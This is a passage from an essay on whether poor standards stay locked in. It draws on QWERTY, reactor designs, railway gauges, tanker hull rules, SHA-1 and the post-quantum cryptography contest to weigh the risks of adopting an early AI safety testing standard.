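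The second argument works well if somebody owns the better standard. An owner of test B could promise to pay 95 to any state that switched to B and found that no other state followed. With a switching cost of 15, a lone switcher would get 111, slightly more than it had before. If every state believed the promise, they would all switch and the owner would never have to pay. The owner could charge each state almost 5 to use B and still leave it better off.

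A safety standard for states may have no such owner. If a government institute or a standards committee publishes a test for anyone to use, nobody profits from its spread or has a commercial reason to insure the first states to adopt it. A company that sells AI evaluations might have such a reason, but it would profit from wider use of its test even if the test were no better than the old one. The company behind A, the old test, would have just as much reason to defend it. A rich government could offer the insurance instead, if it cared enough about the outcome and the other states trusted it.

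Few states and companies can build the most capable AI systems, so bargaining in a small group looks more promising. But Spulber expects bargaining to be easy partly because the parties are not adversaries, and the leading AI powers often are. Formal committees don't remove the conflict either. Economists model them as wars of attrition, in which the supporters of each proposal hold out, hoping the other side will give in first. Farrell and Klemperer explain that the delays can be very long when a standard needs almost everyone's consent, because a party that gives way gains nothing until the others do too. They also cite Simcoe's study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Simcoe found that its work took longer when the participants had more patents or commercial interests at stake.

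Laboratories could make scores on A and B easier to compare by running both tests on the same models for a while and publishing a conversion table. But the table would not provide information about dangers that A had not measured.

### What is different about safety

The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey assumes that those who don't adopt a product are unaffected by how many others do. That is reasonable for many products but not for safety standards, because an accident in one country can hurt people in another. A state that keeps the old test may still be safer because its neighbours use a better one.

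To include this in the game, suppose each state that uses B makes a cross-border accident less likely, which adds 0.3 to the payoff of each of the 100 states, itself included. If all the states use B, each gets an extra 30. With a switching cost of 25, a joint move would now leave each state with 135 instead of 105, which is more than the 110 it gets from A. Their lock-in is therefore now inefficient, although they were right to keep A before.

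The states' own incentive to switch has hardly changed, though. A state that moves to B creates a safety benefit of 30 for the world and keeps only 0.3 of it. The number of states that must join before joining is worthwhile falls only from 54 to 53. A group that judged the better test only by what each member was willing to do would badly underestimate its value.

The difficulty is worse if the test has little or no network effect. With none, a state that moved to B would gain 20 from the better test and 0.3 as its own share of the safety benefit, at a cost of 25. It would do better to keep A whatever the others did, although a joint move would make every state 25 better off. This is the same prisoners' dilemma as in the climate treaties, so an agreement to move together would need a penalty or reward to make states comply.

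A poor safety standard is also harder to recognise than most poor products. A typist can time herself on two keyboards, but the users of a weak safety test may notice nothing for years, because serious accidents are rare even under a poor standard. If the yearly chance of a disaster were 2 per cent under test A and 1 per cent under test B, the chance of ten years without one would be about 82 per cent under A and 90 per cent under B. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that A was good enough.

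The states in the game all knew that B was better. If they couldn't tell, they would have no reason to leave A, even if someone offered to organise the move and pay for it. By Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, this might not count as a failure, since nobody had passed up an improvement they knew about. The danger to the public would be the same. An accident could expose the weakness of A and give every state a reason to switch at the same time, but only after people had been harmed.

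## QWERTY and the disputed evidence for inefficient lock-in

The third premise of the lock-in argument is that a poor choice would persist after better ones appear. In the game of one hundred states, test B was better by assumption. A historical case of inefficient lock-in requires evidence that a better alternative existed, that people knew about it at the time, and that switching would have repaid its cost. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether any real case meets all three conditions, most of all about the QWERTY keyboard.

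### David's account of the keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in October 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the result. Typebars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the machine then printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keyboard, which was originally alphabetical, to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over the manufacturing, and its mechanics made most of the remaining changes.

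QWERTY had little hold on the market at first. A typewriter cost $125, and the United States probably had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rival manufacturers then brought out machines that avoided the jamming problem, some with an "Ideal" keyboard. Its main row held DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

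David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. This indirect network effect made QWERTY more attractive as more typists learned it and more offices bought it. Typists' training was also hard to undo, while keyboards were becoming cheaper to alter, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David used Arthur's early work to argue that even Remington's tiny lead could have been enough to make QWERTY the standard, especially if buyers expected it to win.

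Paul David concluded that competition had driven the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He presented QWERTY's history as an illustration and did not claim to know how often such premature standardization happens.

This account of how QWERTY spread could also explain the spread of an excellent keyboard, so the claim that QWERTY was the "wrong" choice needs separate evidence. Most of David's evidence concerned a much later rival, the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented with William Dealey in the 1930s. David noted that Dvorak typists had long held most of the world's speed-typing records. He also cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which he took to show that retraining a group of typists on the Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within their first ten days back at full-time work.

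### The Navy study and Strong's study

Parkinson, an advocate of the Dvorak layout who had converted his own typewriter to it, describes it in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard* (1972). The left hand types all the vowels and the right hand types the consonants that most often go with them, so the hands tend to alternate. About 70 per cent of the typing falls on the middle row.

In 1944 the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others extra training on QWERTY. In the 1950s, when many businesses and government agencies were considering switching keyboards, the US General Services Administration asked Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, to test the earlier results.

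| | Navy, 1944 | Strong, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrained on Dvorak** | 14 typists | 10 typists |
| **Comparison group on QWERTY** | 18 typists | 10 typists of matched skill |
| **Daily training on Dvorak** | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| **Time needed to regain old speed** | 52 hours on average | Well over 100 hours |
| **Result** | Dvorak group gained 75% after 83 hours, QWERTY group gained 28% | Once back at their old speed, the Dvorak typists improved more slowly than the QWERTY typists |

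Most of these figures come from *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular article by Liebowitz and Margolis in *Reason* magazine. Parkinson gives the Navy gains as 74 and 26 per cent. The 52-hour figure comes from MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page by a Dvorak typist.

Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the Navy report. Several large libraries didn't have it, and they eventually found a copy at Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They suspect that the economists who cited the study had never read it.

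Their first complaint is about the choice of typists. The Dvorak group started at 32 words a minute, well below the Navy's standard of competence, although its members had nearly average IQs and well above average dexterity. Typists with those abilities should have improved a good deal on any keyboard. The report omits the same information for the QWERTY group, as well as how the Navy picked that group and who trained it.

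The report also scored the two groups differently. Three of the QWERTY typists began with a net speed of zero, so the report averaged that group's first four tests to get its starting speed and its last four to get its final speed. For the Dvorak group, it used only the first test and the last. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests, by itself, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Undoing it would close much of the gap between the keyboards. Averaging was a reasonable way to deal with scores of zero, but the report should have done it for both groups.

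Strong reported that Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, had conducted the Navy experiment himself. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard and had received at least $130,000 in research grants for his earlier keyboard studies. The Navy report's foreword also mentions two previous groups whose trials "were not truly fair tests", which leaves open the possibility that the Navy set aside less favourable results.

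Even on the Navy's figures, ten days looks a little optimistic. If the typists did no useful work during 83 hours of training and were 75 per cent faster afterwards, they would need about 111 hours of typing to catch up, or 14 eight-hour days. That would still be a very high return. According to Parkinson, the Navy asked for bids on 2,000 Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury's procurement division refused the request. Dvorak heard a rumour that officials feared having to convert 800,000 government typewriters at $25 each, and then perhaps convert them all back.

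Strong's experiment was better controlled, and it tested whether employers should retrain the typists they already have. He concluded that employers should not. *Consider, from the post-WWII New York Times* (2014), a blog post, quotes the newspaper's report that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate.

But Strong was not neutral either. *Dvorak keyboard*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, quotes a 1949 letter in which he explained that he had developed a great deal of material for raising output on the standard keyboard, and therefore opposed buying new keyboards and retraining typists. His groups were small, and all his typists already knew QWERTY. The experiment is fair evidence about retraining, but provides very little evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

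Two later studies support Strong on how long QWERTY typists need to regain their old speed after switching to Dvorak. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster after 104 hours on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists reached up to 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a second group the same amount of extra practice on QWERTY.

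The evidence on beginners is more favourable to Dvorak but less reliable. Time magazine reported that children at the University of Chicago's demonstration school learned to type twice as fast on the Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak and his co-authors compared such pupils with students of other ages at conventional high schools, who took different tests in classes of different lengths. The advantage also seemed to shrink as training went on. Parkinson describes a programme in Tacoma in which 2,700 pupils took Dvorak classes. He reports that senior high school pupils learned in a third of the usual time, but the programme does not seem to have assigned them to keyboards at random, and its organisers chose pupils who wanted to type for personal use.

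### Would switching have paid?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY was "about as good a design as any alternative". They relied on the typing experiments and on ergonomic studies, which analyse how hands and fingers move. According to Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, three of those ergonomic studies put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in such numbers, but Kay replied that an advantage of a few per cent normally wins in a competitive market unless something blocks it.

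Whether a typist or an employer would have switched depends heavily on how much faster Dvorak is. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours, during which a typist does no useful work. If Dvorak is 5 per cent faster, the typist needs 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to recover those hours. At 2.3 per cent it takes more than two years. At the Navy's 75 per cent it takes less than three and a half weeks.

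The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David (1999) called this test circular in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, because it assumes that someone would have profited by correcting any market failure. In his view, it confuses what is profitable for one firm, given the keyboards everyone else uses, with what would be best for all firms together.

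Both sides seem to be partly right. If Dvorak's keyboard had been 75 per cent faster, the insurance company would have recovered its costs within weeks, before many of its typists had left. So many large employers turned Dvorak down for decades that there is strong evidence its advantage wasn't that large. But an advantage of 5 per cent could easily go unused. The company would have to wait a year to recover its costs, and it would lose out whenever a retrained typist took another job. David made this point about typing skills in 1985. Yet typists who learned Dvorak at school could have been 5 per cent faster for their whole careers, with no retraining costs, if offices had bought machines to match. The persistence of QWERTY therefore all but rules out a large advantage for Dvorak but is compatible with a small one.

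Computers have since made the hardware cheap to switch, but few people have switched. The typist behind the MIT page did, and eventually reached 90 words a minute on Dvorak and 80 on QWERTY. He valued Dvorak mainly because the discomfort in his wrists went away, which he attributes to the shorter finger movements. That is one person's experience, but a few months of speed tests would probably miss differences in comfort over years of typing.

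David also asked why sceptics, who want evidence that the losses from lock-in are large, shouldn't have to show that the losses are small. Economic theory gives no reason to presume that a market with network effects ends up near the best outcome, and nobody can observe what would have happened if history had gone differently. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that markets got the keyboard right. But it doesn't help the lock-in argument much, because anyone who opposes an early AI safety standard on the ground that poor standards persist is making an empirical claim and needs some evidence for it.

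### Whether QWERTY's rivals had a fair chance

Dvorak's keyboard appeared decades after QWERTY had become the standard. If the industry made an avoidable mistake, it did so in the 1890s, when the alternatives were the Ideal keyboard and a few others.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that these rivals had every opportunity to compete. Offices buying their first typewriter usually had no typists yet, so a maker with a better keyboard could have trained people from scratch. Some histories give great weight to Frank McGurrin's win on a Remington in Cincinnati in July 1888, when he was supposedly the only touch typist in the world. But newspapers of the time reported many such contests, and other machines did well in them. In early 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. A companion typed 129 words a minute on the same make of machine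 while blindfolded.

Those speeds suggest that the Caligraph was no worse than the Remington, so they don't explain why its layout disappeared. In *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, Yasuoka and Yasuoka (2010) attribute the disappearance to consolidation among typewriter makers. In 1893 Remington, Caligraph and three other leading makers came under one holding company, known as the Typewriter Trust. All five adopted QWERTY, and by 1898 it was the standard in practice. If the Caligraph lost its keyboard after its maker joined forces with Remington, the loss is weak evidence that typists had rejected the layout. The consolidation also makes QWERTY's success look less like the result of many separate decisions than David's account suggests.

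Alternatives to QWERTY existed in the 1890s and people knew about them, but it is uncertain whether any of them was better. David preferred the Ideal keyboard because its main row held the most common letters. Dvorak's layout also puts common letters there, and trials of it have not settled whether it is better than QWERTY.

### A good keyboard for an obsolete machine

Yasuoka and Yasuoka dispute the claim, made by Parkinson and others, that Sholes arranged the keys to slow typists down. They point out that many of the first users were telegraph operators, who had to type as fast as messages arrived, so a deliberately slow keyboard would have been useless to them.

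Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, offers a better explanation of the layout, based on how the typewriter worked. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. With 44 typebars, Sholes could separate many of the letters with numbers and punctuation marks, but some letters had to be next to each other. Kay argues that Sholes chose letters that rarely occur together in English. On the Remington No. 7 of 1896, the neighbouring letters ran QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and it's hard to think of many words that contain FV or HN.

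Kay then counted how often letters that neighbour each other on the machine occur in succession in *A Tale of Two Cities*, and how often this would happen if the same machine used another layout.

| Layout on the Remington No. 7 | Risky pairs in the novel | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| **QWERTY** | 158 | 860 words |
| **Dvorak** | 5,099 | 27 words |
| **Alphabetical** | 9,649 | 14 words |

The comparison keeps the Remington's way of linking keys to typebars, so it may be unfair to a layout designed for a different machine. But on the Remington, QWERTY was very good at preventing jams. The German, French and Italian versions each move a few letters, and Kay argues that these changes kept rare letter pairs together in those languages too.

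Yasuoka and Yasuoka deny that Sholes arranged the typebars to separate common pairs. They think the layout grew out of a series of requests and compromises. For instance, American telegraph operators often confused the code for Z with the code for SE, so it helped to have S near both Z and E. They also measured an early machine and found the typebars for E and R, the second most common pair in English, only 16 degrees apart. This probably isn't a serious objection to Kay, because a ring of 44 typebars has one about every 8 degrees, so another typebar would have hung between E and R. Kay's trials on an 1896 Remington confirmed that one typebar in between was enough separation.

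Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and describe QWERTY as part of a sophisticated strategy for protecting the invention. They examined about 600 letters, patents and other documents belonging to Sholes's partner, James Densmore, and found surprisingly little about the keyboard. They interpret this as secrecy, because a patent on the layout would have revealed the principle behind it, but the lack of discussion is weak evidence that there was a secret. In one of the few letters that discuss the new keyboard, from November 1872, Densmore wrote that the change made "but little or no difference", although he thought it better for all the machines to be alike.

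Kay has drawn different conclusions over time from much the same evidence. In 2011 he thought the evidence strongly supported David and Arthur, since QWERTY was a nearly ideal solution to a serious but temporary problem. By 2013 he attributed QWERTY's success to technical merit instead of historical accident. He and Galbraith now want to separate QWERTY from discussions of path dependence altogether.

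The 2011 interpretation seems more useful for judging the third premise. Kay's counts refute the idea that QWERTY was a blunder from the beginning. But typewriters with a visible printing point became dominant around 1900, and computers have no typebars. The layout has lasted more than a century longer than the kind of machine that justified it. The same could happen to an AI safety test if researchers fitted it closely to the weaknesses of early models and laboratories kept using it after those models were gone. QWERTY's users seem to have lost little as a result, but relying on an outdated safety test might do more harm, depending on what the test missed.

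### Light-water reactors

The choice between nuclear reactor designs has higher stakes, and the designs are harder to compare. Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. The main alternatives were gas-cooled reactors, which Britain and France developed, and Canada's heavy-water reactors. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that light-water reactors came to dominate even though many people considered them inferior.

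Cowan traces the lead of light water reactors to the US Navy, which wanted a reactor for submarines and spent heavily on the design. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Two years later, the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor that came out of the naval programme. When utilities began to order reactors in large numbers, light water was the design that American manufacturers knew best. General Electric and Westinghouse sold some early plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but every plant added to the industry's experience with light water, which made it harder for other designs to compete. Even France abandoned its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

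This fits what David means by a historical accident. In his 1999 paper, he explains that the decisive choice need not be random or irrational, as long as the people who made it gave little weight to the consequences that matter later. The Navy had good reasons to choose a compact reactor for submarines, but a power station on land does not need one so compact.

Engineers knew about the alternatives to light-water reactors throughout, so this case meets one test for inefficient lock-in that is hard to meet with the keyboard. But it is unclear whether any of the alternatives was better. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors turned about 40 per cent of their heat into electricity, compared with about a third for light water, but they also suffered long delays and large cost overruns. Supporters of the gas-cooled design can reply that light water had its own expensive mistakes and more chances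 to learn from them. Nobody can make a fair comparison because the rival designs never got as much experience as light water.

By the 1970s, a single utility would probably have lost money by choosing a less developed reactor. It is unknown whether a joint programme would have repaid its cost. The harm from lock-in can therefore be hard to detect, because when everyone uses one standard, there is little evidence about what the alternatives could have become. The same could happen in AI testing if nearly all the research went into the method that regulators already accepted.

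### Changing the railway gauge

In other cases a whole group did switch together. In the early 1880s, most railways in the American South had rails 5 feet apart, while most elsewhere in the country used Stephenson's gauge or something very close to it. Where the two met, workers had to transfer the freight or put different wheels under the wagons.

The Southern companies agreed to change together. On 31 May and 1 June 1886 they converted about 13,000 miles of track, mostly by moving one rail three inches inwards. Crews had prepared the track in advance and had started adapting the engines and wagons. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both networks.

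The railway companies could arrange this through the cartel they already used to set freight rates. In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020), Daniel Gross studied the cartel's traffic records and found that the change moved much freight from steamships to railways, but did not affect total shipments or prices on the routes he examined. So the railways seem to have profited from switching, while their customers gained less than they might have from a more competitive industry. Gross argues that collusion may have helped make the change possible.

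The episode is good evidence that a large group can abandon a standard almost overnight. But the Southern companies switched to join a much larger network, not to get a better gauge. Engineers would usually prefer the slightly broader gauge they gave up. In the game of one hundred states, the companies resemble a minority that moves to the test most states already use. Each company could see that the larger network existed and would last, but a group that leaves a universal standard for a new one has no such assurance.

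Britain could have chosen the Great Western Railway's broad gauge, with rails just over 7 feet apart. A royal commission arranged trials of it against Stephenson's gauge in 1845, and the broad-gauge engines were faster. The commissioners still recommended Stephenson's gauge, mainly because it already had about seven times as many miles of line. Parliament required it for most new passenger lines in 1846, and the Great Western converted the last of its broad-gauge track in 1892.

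In this case, people knew that the broad gauge performed better and had even raced it against its rival. It is harder to say whether adopting it would have been worth the expense. Converting the existing lines would have been expensive, and broad-gauge lines also cost more to build. But Britain had only a little over 2,000 miles of railway, and most of the world's lines had not yet been built. If later builders had also chosen the broad gauge, a change that looked too expensive in 1845 might have repaid its cost many times over. That depends on the value of a broader gauge, which engineers still had to weigh against the tighter curves and cheaper construction that a narrower one allowed.

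### Laboratory experiments

In an experiment, the researchers can determine which option is better. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had players choose repeatedly between two platforms, each worth more to a player when suitable partners also used it. One platform gave everyone a higher payoff if they all chose it, but the worse one could have a head start. The players did not get stuck on the worse platform. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger exists "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, as quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

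Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects* (2012), Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey had players choose between two technologies. Everyone did best if they all chose the better one, but it could be the riskier choice because the others might not join. Both the reward and the risk affected what players chose. The researchers measured the risk partly by each technology's tipping point. By that measure, B would be the safer choice in the game of one hundred states if no state had yet chosen, but once every state uses A, the first to switch to B takes the risk.

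An older experiment shows how badly a group can coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose numbers from 1 to 7. Each player's payoff rose with the lowest number anyone in the group chose and fell with the player's own number. The players knew that each would get $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, and that a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 would get only 10 cents. Within a few rounds the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round most players were choosing 1.

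Group size made a large difference. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. Talking can also help. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found in 2007 that groups were much more likely to reach the best outcome in games of this kind when players could send free messages before each round. The few governments and companies that matter most for AI would be closer to the small groups, and they can talk to each other. But the players in these experiments all wanted the same result, whereas governments may disagree about which standard is best and have reasons to conceal their preferences.

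Groups stuck in a poor outcome can sometimes recover. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper first let groups fall into a poor outcome in a similar game, then raised the reward for coordinating. Many groups improved, and a large increase worked no better than a small one. When the reward was lowered again, the groups that had improved mostly stayed at the better outcome. A temporary inducement might therefore be enough to move the users of an AI test to a better one. But the participants had no retraining to pay for and no laws to amend, so switching AI tests would probably be harder.

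### Persistence and harm

The historical record supports the claim that standards persist. QWERTY and Stephenson's railway gauge have both lasted well over a century, and light-water reactors kept their lead long after the Navy chose them. But David warned against treating the keyboard and the gauge as typical, since most such arrangements are disrupted more often.

The evidence that bad standards persist is much weaker. None of the historical cases has both a clearly better alternative known at the time and good evidence that a joint switch would have been worthwhile. The British railway gauge perhaps comes closest, but the commissioners had a reasonable case for keeping the gauge most lines already used. In the experiments, people do stay with an option they all know is worse, but only for as long as a session lasts.

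The history makes the most extreme kind of lock-in unlikely, where a standard survives for decades even though each user could abandon it alone and soon recover the cost of switching. It provides much less evidence about smaller losses, or about losses that fall on people who have no say in the choice. An office bears the loss from its own slow typists, so it has more reason to seek an improvement than a developer does when its poor safety test mostly endangers other people.

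## Safety standards that proved hard to replace

Standards for oil tankers, cryptography and car crash tests are meant to protect people, so they are a better guide than the standard keyboard layout to how long a poor AI safety standard might last.

### Double-hull and mid-deck tankers

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The US Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers carrying oil in American waters and set a timetable for excluding older, single-hulled ones. A double hull has an outer and an inner shell with a gap between them, so a rock must break through both before oil escapes.

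The main alternative was the mid-deck tanker, which the Japanese government proposed. It has double sides but a single bottom, and a horizontal deck divides its cargo tanks into upper and lower tanks. The deck keeps the pressure of the oil at the bottom of the ship below that of the sea outside. If the bottom is 20 metres below the waterline, seawater presses on each square metre with a weight of about 20.5 tonnes. Oil filling a tank 26 metres deep would press back with about 22 tonnes, so it would pour out through a hole. In a lower tank 12 metres deep, the oil would press with about 10 tonnes, so seawater would flow in instead.

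In November 1990 the United States proposed to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, that all countries require double hulls on oil tankers. The IMO adopted a rule in March 1992 that also allowed the mid-deck design. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995), the United States reserved its position, partly because of the mid-deck. Maritime Reporter's *Double Hull Update* explains that the Americans wanted any alternative to be proven before the IMO accepted it. But nobody was building a mid-deck tanker at the time, so there was no experience at sea by which to judge the design.

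Studies comparing the mid-deck design with the double hull didn't produce a clear winner. The International Maritime Organization's *Explanatory notes on matters related to the accidental oil outflow performance* (2004) reports that the IMO's own comparison found the mid-deck performed at least as well overall, although each design did better than the other in some conditions. The Transportation Research Board's *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001) describes two American studies. In 1991 the National Research Council found no design better than the double hull in every kind of accident. In 1992 Herbert Engineering, working for the Coast Guard, estimated the chance of spilling nothing, the average spill, and the spill in the most severe accidents. The mid-deck did best in the most severe accidents, but it was more likely to spill at least some oil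 after damage to the bottom.

The choice therefore depended on how to weigh a few large spills against many small ones. The Coast Guard gave most weight to avoiding any spill, because it interpreted the Clean Water Act as prohibiting every discharge of oil. The IMO later adopted a formula that combined all three measures, but it chose the weights so that the double hull and the mid-deck would count as equivalent. The formula is therefore not independent evidence that the two designs were equivalent.

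Later work by the Transportation Research Board gives some support to the Coast Guard's emphasis. After simulating 11,200 spills, its committee estimated that a spill of 50 million gallons does only about 8 times as much environmental damage as one of 500,000. As an invented example, suppose that in the same set of accidents a double-hulled ship has one spill of 50 million gallons and a mid-deck ship has 20 spills of 500,000. The double-hulled ship would lose five times as much oil but do less than half the damage. The committee itself compared double hulls only with single hulls, because it lacked detailed plans of the alternatives, but it suggested that the Coast Guard try the method on the mid-deck.

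Shipowners were much less evenly divided than the studies. Double-hulled ships made up 4 per cent of the world's tankers in 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), and 39 per cent of tanker capacity by early 2001. By then nobody had built a mid-deck tanker or any other alternative. The Transportation Research Board attributes this to the American rule, which set the standard for the world because most tankers might trade with the United States at some time. The United States accounted for about 30 per cent of the oil moved by sea. A shipowner who ordered a mid-deck tanker would have given up that trade for the life of the ship, and would probably have had trouble selling it.

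It is hard to say how much market access contributed to the spread of double hulls. The IMO rule, which applied to ships ordered from July 1993, would have ended the building of large single-hulled tankers anyway. But it accepted both the double hull and the mid-deck, so it doesn't explain why owners all chose the double hull. Access to American ports probably explains most of that choice. Liability may also have mattered, because minor spills were the mid-deck's weakness and some in the industry would support an alternative only if it didn't make them liable for such spills. By 2001 the industry had also invested heavily in double hulls and had little interest in promoting anything else.

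Changing the American rule would have been difficult too. The Coast Guard concluded in 1995 that it couldn't accept another design unless Congress amended the Act, although the Transportation Research Board later interpreted the Act as allowing equivalent designs. According to Maritime Reporter's *Mid-Deck Design In Doubt, Afterliests At Navy Research Center* (1992), two New Jersey congressmen had persuaded 37 colleagues to sign a letter urging the Coast Guard to reject the mid-deck as an equivalent.

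In Oil & Gas Journal's *Intertanko Promotes New Tanker Design*, an official of Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, warned that concentrating on double hulls would cause a "technological freeze". Something like that seems to have happened, but the lock-in may have done little harm, since the studies didn't show that the mid-deck design was better.

The haste did more obvious harm to the design details of double hulls. Before 1990, builders had used double hulls mainly on tankers under 40,000 tonnes. Many of the larger ones they then began to build had cargo tanks that spanned the ship's full width. The National Research Council calculated that these ships would spill about twice as much on average as double-hulled ships with lengthwise walls dividing their tanks. In extreme accidents they would do worse than the old single hulls. Four of the 19 double-hull designs it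 analysed could also become unstable during loading or unloading, despite complying with the regulations.

The IMO drafted a stability rule for new ships, which the National Research Council expected to take effect in 1999, and in 2004 it adopted a limit on average outflow. The IMO could correct these faults without asking anyone to give up the double hull.

Single-hulled tankers took much longer to disappear. The final deadline for phasing them out of American waters was 1 January 2015, almost 26 years after the *Exxon Valdez* accident. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) explains that single-hulled ships were difficult to convert and that retiring them faster would have disrupted world shipping. The National Research Council put the extra cost of a double-hulled world fleet at about $30 billion over 20 years, or 10 cents per barrel of oil. The cost would have been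 higher if owners had had to scrap ships long before they wore out.

### SHA-1

The cryptographic method SHA-1 is a clearer case, because experts agreed that its replacement was better. SHA-1 calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of a computer file. NIST published it in 1995 as a US government standard, and people around the world adopted it. A digital signature normally covers the hash instead of the whole file, so it is safe only if nobody can make two files with the same hash. Otherwise a fraudster could get someone to sign a harmless contract and then attach the signature to a different one.

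A SHA-1 hash has 160 binary digits, and someone trying files at random would need about 2^80 attempts to find two with the same hash. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed fewer than 2^69 attempts, about 2,000 times less work. That was still an enormous calculation, but computers would get faster and the method might improve. In February 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, used about 9 quintillion SHA-1 calculations to produce two different PDF files with the same hash.

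A replacement for SHA-1 had been available since 2002, when NIST published the SHA-2 family of methods. In 2006 NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010, but it later gave them until the end of 2013 to stop creating new signatures with it.

A website proves its identity with a certificate that the visitor's browser must be able to check, so websites faced a network effect when switching to SHA-2 certificates. Windows XP couldn't handle them until an update in 2008, and a site that switched would turn away visitors with older versions. As late as December 2015, Facebook's head of security, Alex Stamos, estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of browsers in use couldn't handle SHA-2 certificates.

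The switch happened once browser makers and certificate issuers set dates for it. Issuers had to stop providing new SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, and Google's Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public issuers in January 2017. Chrome's change came about 12 years after Wang, Yin and Yu announced their attack, and a few weeks before the two PDF files appeared.

In 2022 NIST announced that it would retire the hash function SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030, almost 26 years after the first attack. Some of the remaining uses are safe even if an attacker can create two files with the same hash, so the 26-year figure exaggerates the danger.

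SHA-1 comes closer to inefficient lock-in than QWERTY does. People knew that SHA-2 was stronger, and websites eventually managed to switch. It is uncertain whether they should have switched sooner. There is no well-known case of criminals using a SHA-1 collision to cause serious harm, so it may have been sensible to wait until most people had newer browsers.

That kind of waiting can go wrong, as it did with MD5, an older hash method. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, but Microsoft kept using the method in one of its certificate systems. In 2012 investigators discovered that the makers of the Flame spyware had exploited this to disguise their software as a Microsoft update.

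### The post-quantum contest

NIST used a public contest to find protection against quantum computers, which could one day break many of the encryption and signature methods now in use. In 2016 it invited cryptographers to submit new methods and to look for weaknesses in one another's. It accepted 69 submissions as complete and eliminated most of them over several rounds.

By July 2020 Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures. Cryptographers had known its basic method since 2005. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed he could recover a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop.

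SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, lasted a little longer. NIST advanced it to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced an attack that broke its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997. Experts can therefore overlook a fatal weakness for years even when the knowledge needed to find it is already published.

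If NIST had standardized all three signature finalists in 2020, it would have had to withdraw Rainbow within two years, just as companies were building it into their products. NIST didn't publish its first three post-quantum standards until August 2024, so the two failures did little damage.

Some secrets sent during the eight years of testing may eventually come out, though, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages and read them later if a suitable quantum computer becomes available. Even with carefully chosen replacements, the old methods are hard to abandon. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could break the old methods, but a draft NIST timetable from November 2024 would let agencies keep using some of them until 2035.

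### Crash-test dummies

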